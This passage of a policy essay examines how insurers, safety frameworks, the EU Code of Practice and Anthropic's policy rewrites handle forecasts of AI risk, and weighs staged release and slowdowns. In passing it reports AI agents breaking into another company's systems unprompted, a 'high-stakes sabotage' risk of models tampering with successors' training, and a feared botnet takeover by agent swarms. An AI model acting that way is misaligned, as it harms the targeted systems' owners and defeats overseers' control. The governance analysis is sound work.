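Suppose 1,000 companies buy a policy and 20 make a claim each year, for an average of $500,000. The expected loss is 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 per company. If the insurer needs 30% of the premium for expenses, profit and a safety margin, it charges $10,000 / 0.7, or about $14,300. Anyone who knows that percentage can calculate the insurer's forecast of losses from the premium.

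An insurer pricing a new risk doesn't know how often claims will occur or how much they will cost. If it has covered 100 companies for a year without a single claim, the true annual claim rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If nobody knows whether a typical claim would cost $100,000 or $10 million, the expected loss could be anything from almost nothing to $300,000 per company a year. If the insurer charged for the worst case, hardly anyone would buy the policy.

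Claims about AI may also arrive together. If 100 lawsuits each carry a 20% chance of a $10 million loss, the expected bill is $200 million. If the cases are independent, the actual bill will nearly always be between $120 million and $280 million, which an insurer can plan for. If they all depend on whether the courts call AI a product, the bill will be either zero or $1 billion. A flaw in one widely used model could have the same effect by harming thousands of policyholders in the same week.

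Some insurers have responded by declining to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy terms for the industry. An insurer that excludes a risk may have no estimate that it trusts, rather than a forecast of heavy losses. If it expected heavy losses and could estimate them, it could charge a high premium instead. A developer should also be suspicious of a precise estimate of its liability from its own lawyers.

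When insurers withdraw, someone else carries the risk. Hyperdimensional notes that cloud computing companies routinely promise to cover customers' losses from low-risk uses, often out of their own funds. AI developers could do the same, and would offer more generous terms to a florist than to a hospital. Their terms would give some indication of how they rated their own models. For catastrophes, the essay suggests a collective scheme like the federally supported one for American nuclear power, but says that probably nobody can yet quantify the risks it would cover.

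## How safety frameworks and regulators put forecasts to use

An insurer can refuse to cover a risk it can't estimate, but a developer that intends to keep training models can't avoid such risks. Most safety frameworks deal with this uncertainty through if-then commitments, which take effect when a specified condition is met rather than on a set date. In 2023, Anthropic had to decide what it would do when a model required ASL-3 protections, but it did not have to know that this would happen in May 2025.

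### What a trigger leaves to foresight

When it writes the policy, the developer still has to predict which danger will come and which safeguard will work against it. If it has a 70% chance of naming the right danger, and then a 70% chance of choosing a safeguard that works, its commitment has only a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of working against the danger that arrives.

Anthropic has had trouble with both predictions. When it rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers, as well as cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability to watch. It gave no reason, though GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it, largely because of the model's hacking ability. To its credit,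 Anthropic did this without a written trigger requiring it, but a reader of the new policy in March would not have expected cyberattacks to be the reason.

The same rewrite added the risk of "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with wide access to a company's systems could tamper with how its successors are trained or used. Later events have given more support to that addition. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without a criminal directing them.

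The old policy heavily emphasized stopping thieves from copying a model. Karnofsky, who led its rewrite, is no longer sure this was the best security goal. He worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

A trigger also has to be unambiguous. The February version set one at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity without adding computing power may speed up progress by much less than a factor of two, so a model could meet the productivity definition long before the other. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of AI progress.

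### The EU's forecasting duty

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to divide serious risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1, the developer then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier.

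The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Developers may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and joint work with other companies, but they have to justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

Measure 1.1 sets no minimum precision, so two developers could make very different forecasts and both comply. Suppose developers A and B both make their estimates at the start of 2027, and each has a model in the next tier by September. Developer B has spread its probability evenly over five years.

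| | Chance by mid-2027 | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2028 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10% | 50% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Developer B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 0.34 |

A's forecast is far more accurate, but B's still has some use. A company that wants its safeguards ready by the date when the chance reaches 10% would aim for mid-2027 under either forecast, and would be ready in time. A company that waits for the 50% date would aim for the end of 2027 under A's forecast or mid-2029 under B's, and would be late in either case.

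Measure 1.3 adds a shorter outlook. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, the developer must check whether its framework still suits its models, including how it expects to develop, sell and use them over the next 12 months. It must check sooner if, for example, a model's abilities have changed materially or probably will. ASL-3 took about 20 months, so a developer that looked only 12 months ahead would learn that it needed something similar about eight months too late. The estimate under Measure 1.1 has no 12-month limit, so it is the better guide to which long projects to start.

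Under Measure 4.2, a developer that can reasonably foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable must address it before going ahead, for instance by restricting the model's release or adding safeguards. An honest forecast that this will happen early may therefore cost the company money, which gives it a reason to prefer a later date.

Measure 4.1 partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin that reflects, among other things, how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose earlier estimates gave dates that were too late should therefore leave a wider margin, but only if someone checks those estimates against what happened. The EU's AI Office could do this, because signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them and log every later change.

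The Office may not have the staff it needs. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the independent experts who had chaired the drafting of this chapter wrote that nobody at the Office was responsible for following the frontier of AI and working out what it meant for enforcement. They asked for a foresight unit with strong technical staff. They also thought that one forecast built into the law was already becoming outdated. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the law's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

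### Dated plans that outsiders can check

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, includes forecasts of the company's own lead times. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers. The method had to do at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as 6 October, 87 days before the deadline.

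The company had stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, without giving a probability, so the forecast is hard to score even though it had a clear deadline. The forecast's Brier score is 0.16 if "moderate confidence" meant 60% and 0.04 if it meant 80%.

Anthropic also met two goals by April, launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. But it postponed the first phase of its long-range security research by four months. Launching a project is much easier than finishing one, and Anthropic judges its own progress, so this is only a fair start. A company can also help a forecast about its own work come true by moving staff onto that work, which it can't do with a forecast about when a danger will arrive.

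Amodei (2026) made a forecast of that second kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He worried that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no probability, and if no swarm tries, nobody will know whether one could have succeeded. The forecast could have been scored without a disaster if he had named a result in a simulated network that would count as success.

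### Anthropic's rewrite of its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this wording in Version 3.0 in February 2026. The table draws on GovAI's comparison of the two versions.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
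|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| Influence of rivals | Start from strong safeguards, and weaken them if rivals' are weaker | Start from weaker safeguards, and strengthen them if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Protecting model weights from states | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the whole industry |
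| Safeguards specified in advance | For two levels beyond current models | For the next level only |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a Risk Report on overall risk every three to six months, and the Roadmap |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to make a serious effort to match any rival's safeguard that works better and costs about the same.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

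Anthropic's main argument for the change was that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic alone stopped, it argued, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The government help that the higher levels assumed had also not come.

Karnofsky's case is more about foresight. He had pushed for the rewrite for about a year, so he was defending his own work. He argues that a binding promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future correctly when it made the promise, but harder to do the right thing if it predicted wrongly. He now thinks good promises are harder to write than he once believed.

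Karnofsky's evidence comes from inside the company. He thinks the ASL-3 commitment worked because resisting jailbreaks was hard but achievable, and a public promise got busy teams in many departments to cooperate. The next level called for protection that nobody knew how to provide in time, and the urgency disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement never applied. A finding that a model had reached that level could have forced the company to stop, so there was enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. Karnofsky felt that pressure, though he doesn't believe that anyone made an unreasonable call.

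On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of the company's most junior researchers, which was one of its thresholds. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety framework dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Karnofsky could say that Anthropic removed a threshold that was distorting people's judgment, while a critic could say that it moved the threshold just as its models reached it.

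Critics say the flexibility removes the restraint that made the policy worth having. GovAI points out that breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A report that finds the risk unacceptable and then explains why the company is going ahead anyway won't have the same effect. Other companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now copy the weaker promises without the reports.

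The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the lost commitments among his complaints about Anthropic's conduct. He also complained that the company had written a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, with nothing binding on how it uses models internally. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing costly choices the company had made for safety, such as strict biological filters and the delay of Mythos. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic doesn't care, but a weaker one to the complaint about commitments, because a company can stop making such choices whenever it likes.

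GovAI's two writers disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option. They never thought a pause was likely, and they value the new reports, especially those on models that the company uses only internally. But they note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and they wanted a greater number of firm promises, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals. They conclude that the change's benefit depends on how Anthropic carries it out and what other companies do.

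Much of this argument depends on whether a company would ever keep a promise to stop. Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Less than six months later, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra under a framework that still had a trigger for pausing. It released the model within a month, so Karnofsky could say that the pause was too short to count. Still, the pause is the best evidence so far that a written trigger can stop work at a leading company.

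His point about pressure is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to the EU's Code, since a signatory may not proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. Anthropic responded by reducing the consequences of a bad finding for the company. Another option is to have someone else make the finding, and Anthropic later took a step toward this. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

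Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version in less than five months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision lets a company correct a bad forecast quickly, but it also makes forecasts harder to score, because the threshold may change before anyone can check the predicted date for crossing it.

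### Preparing with less foresight

A developer can reduce its need for forecasts by building safeguards that work against many dangers, such as better general security. These safeguards usually reduce each danger less than a targeted one would. Suppose one safeguard stops 90% of the harm from a single danger, while another, at the same cost, stops 30% of the harm from every danger. The targeted safeguard is better only if its danger accounts for more than a third of the total risk. The developer therefore still has to know whether any one danger is that large, though it doesn't have to rank them all.

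Broad work also takes staff away from making models more capable. In the months before December 2026, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

A company can also prepare an option before it knows whether it will need it. In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal but no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. He wanted the option to slow down but did not say it was time to do so. The next month, over 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

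Suppose that slowing down would cost 30 and prevent a disaster that would cost 100, and that the chance of disaster is otherwise 15%. Slowing down now is not worthwhile, because it costs 30 to avoid an expected loss of 15. But suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a clear warning, that disaster follows 75% of warnings if nobody slows down, and that it never comes without a warning. A developer could then prepare to slow down, at a cost of 2, and do so only after a warning. This would cost 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 on average and avoid the same expected loss of 15.

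The brake is worth much less if warnings are rare. If only a quarter of disasters came with a warning, the developer would spend 3.5 to avoid an expected loss of 3.75. In biology, the evidence fell into Anthropic's zone of ambiguity, so a company that waited for a clear warning might never have braked.

Staged release lets a developer learn from a small group of users before it releases a model to everyone. The developer has less to predict in advance because some unexpected problems appear while it can still limit the damage. Anthropic staged the release of Mythos, and Amodei estimates that holding the model back from February to June lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. However, staged release doesn't protect against harm that a model causes before anyone outside the company can use it, as in the Hugging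 Face incident.

### Slowing down

Slowing the improvement of models is the most general way to reduce the need for foresight, because it allows more time to prepare every safeguard, including those against dangers nobody has thought of. If progress ran at half speed, ten months' warning would become twenty, about as long as ASL-3 took.

Amodei proposed such a slowdown in his September essay. He had earlier called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He also argues that developers could use the time better now than in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could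 greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step by itself.

Anthropic had also planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but it put this off until January 2027, a delay of six weeks or more, to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so that promise no longer required it to delay training. This fits Karnofsky's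 view that a company can act well without binding itself.

A single delay adds little time, however. Six weeks is less than a tenth of the time that ASL-3 took, yet it could use up half of a three-month lead. If rivals don't slow down as well, one of them may produce a dangerous model just as soon. Delay also postpones AI's potential benefits. Amodei takes this drawback seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

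Outsiders can't easily check such a delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. But it accepts that some date moved, because Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether an industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

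Embedded evaluators could answer part of the first objection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to admit them too. But thezvi finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

A joint slowdown lets a developer keep its lead but is harder to arrange. Competitors that agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei's plan may require waivers from the US government, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). The slowdown also depends on Chinese companies not using the time to catch up.

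Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation that would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research.

A developer can follow the rule without forecasting what the new model will do, as long as there is time to find out. Fourteen days is long enough to run automated tests and adjust a classifier against a new jailbreak. In 60 to 90 days a developer might develop a new kind of defence, but probably couldn't complete a laboratory trial like the one in 2025, where the lab work alone took eight weeks and the results came out months later.
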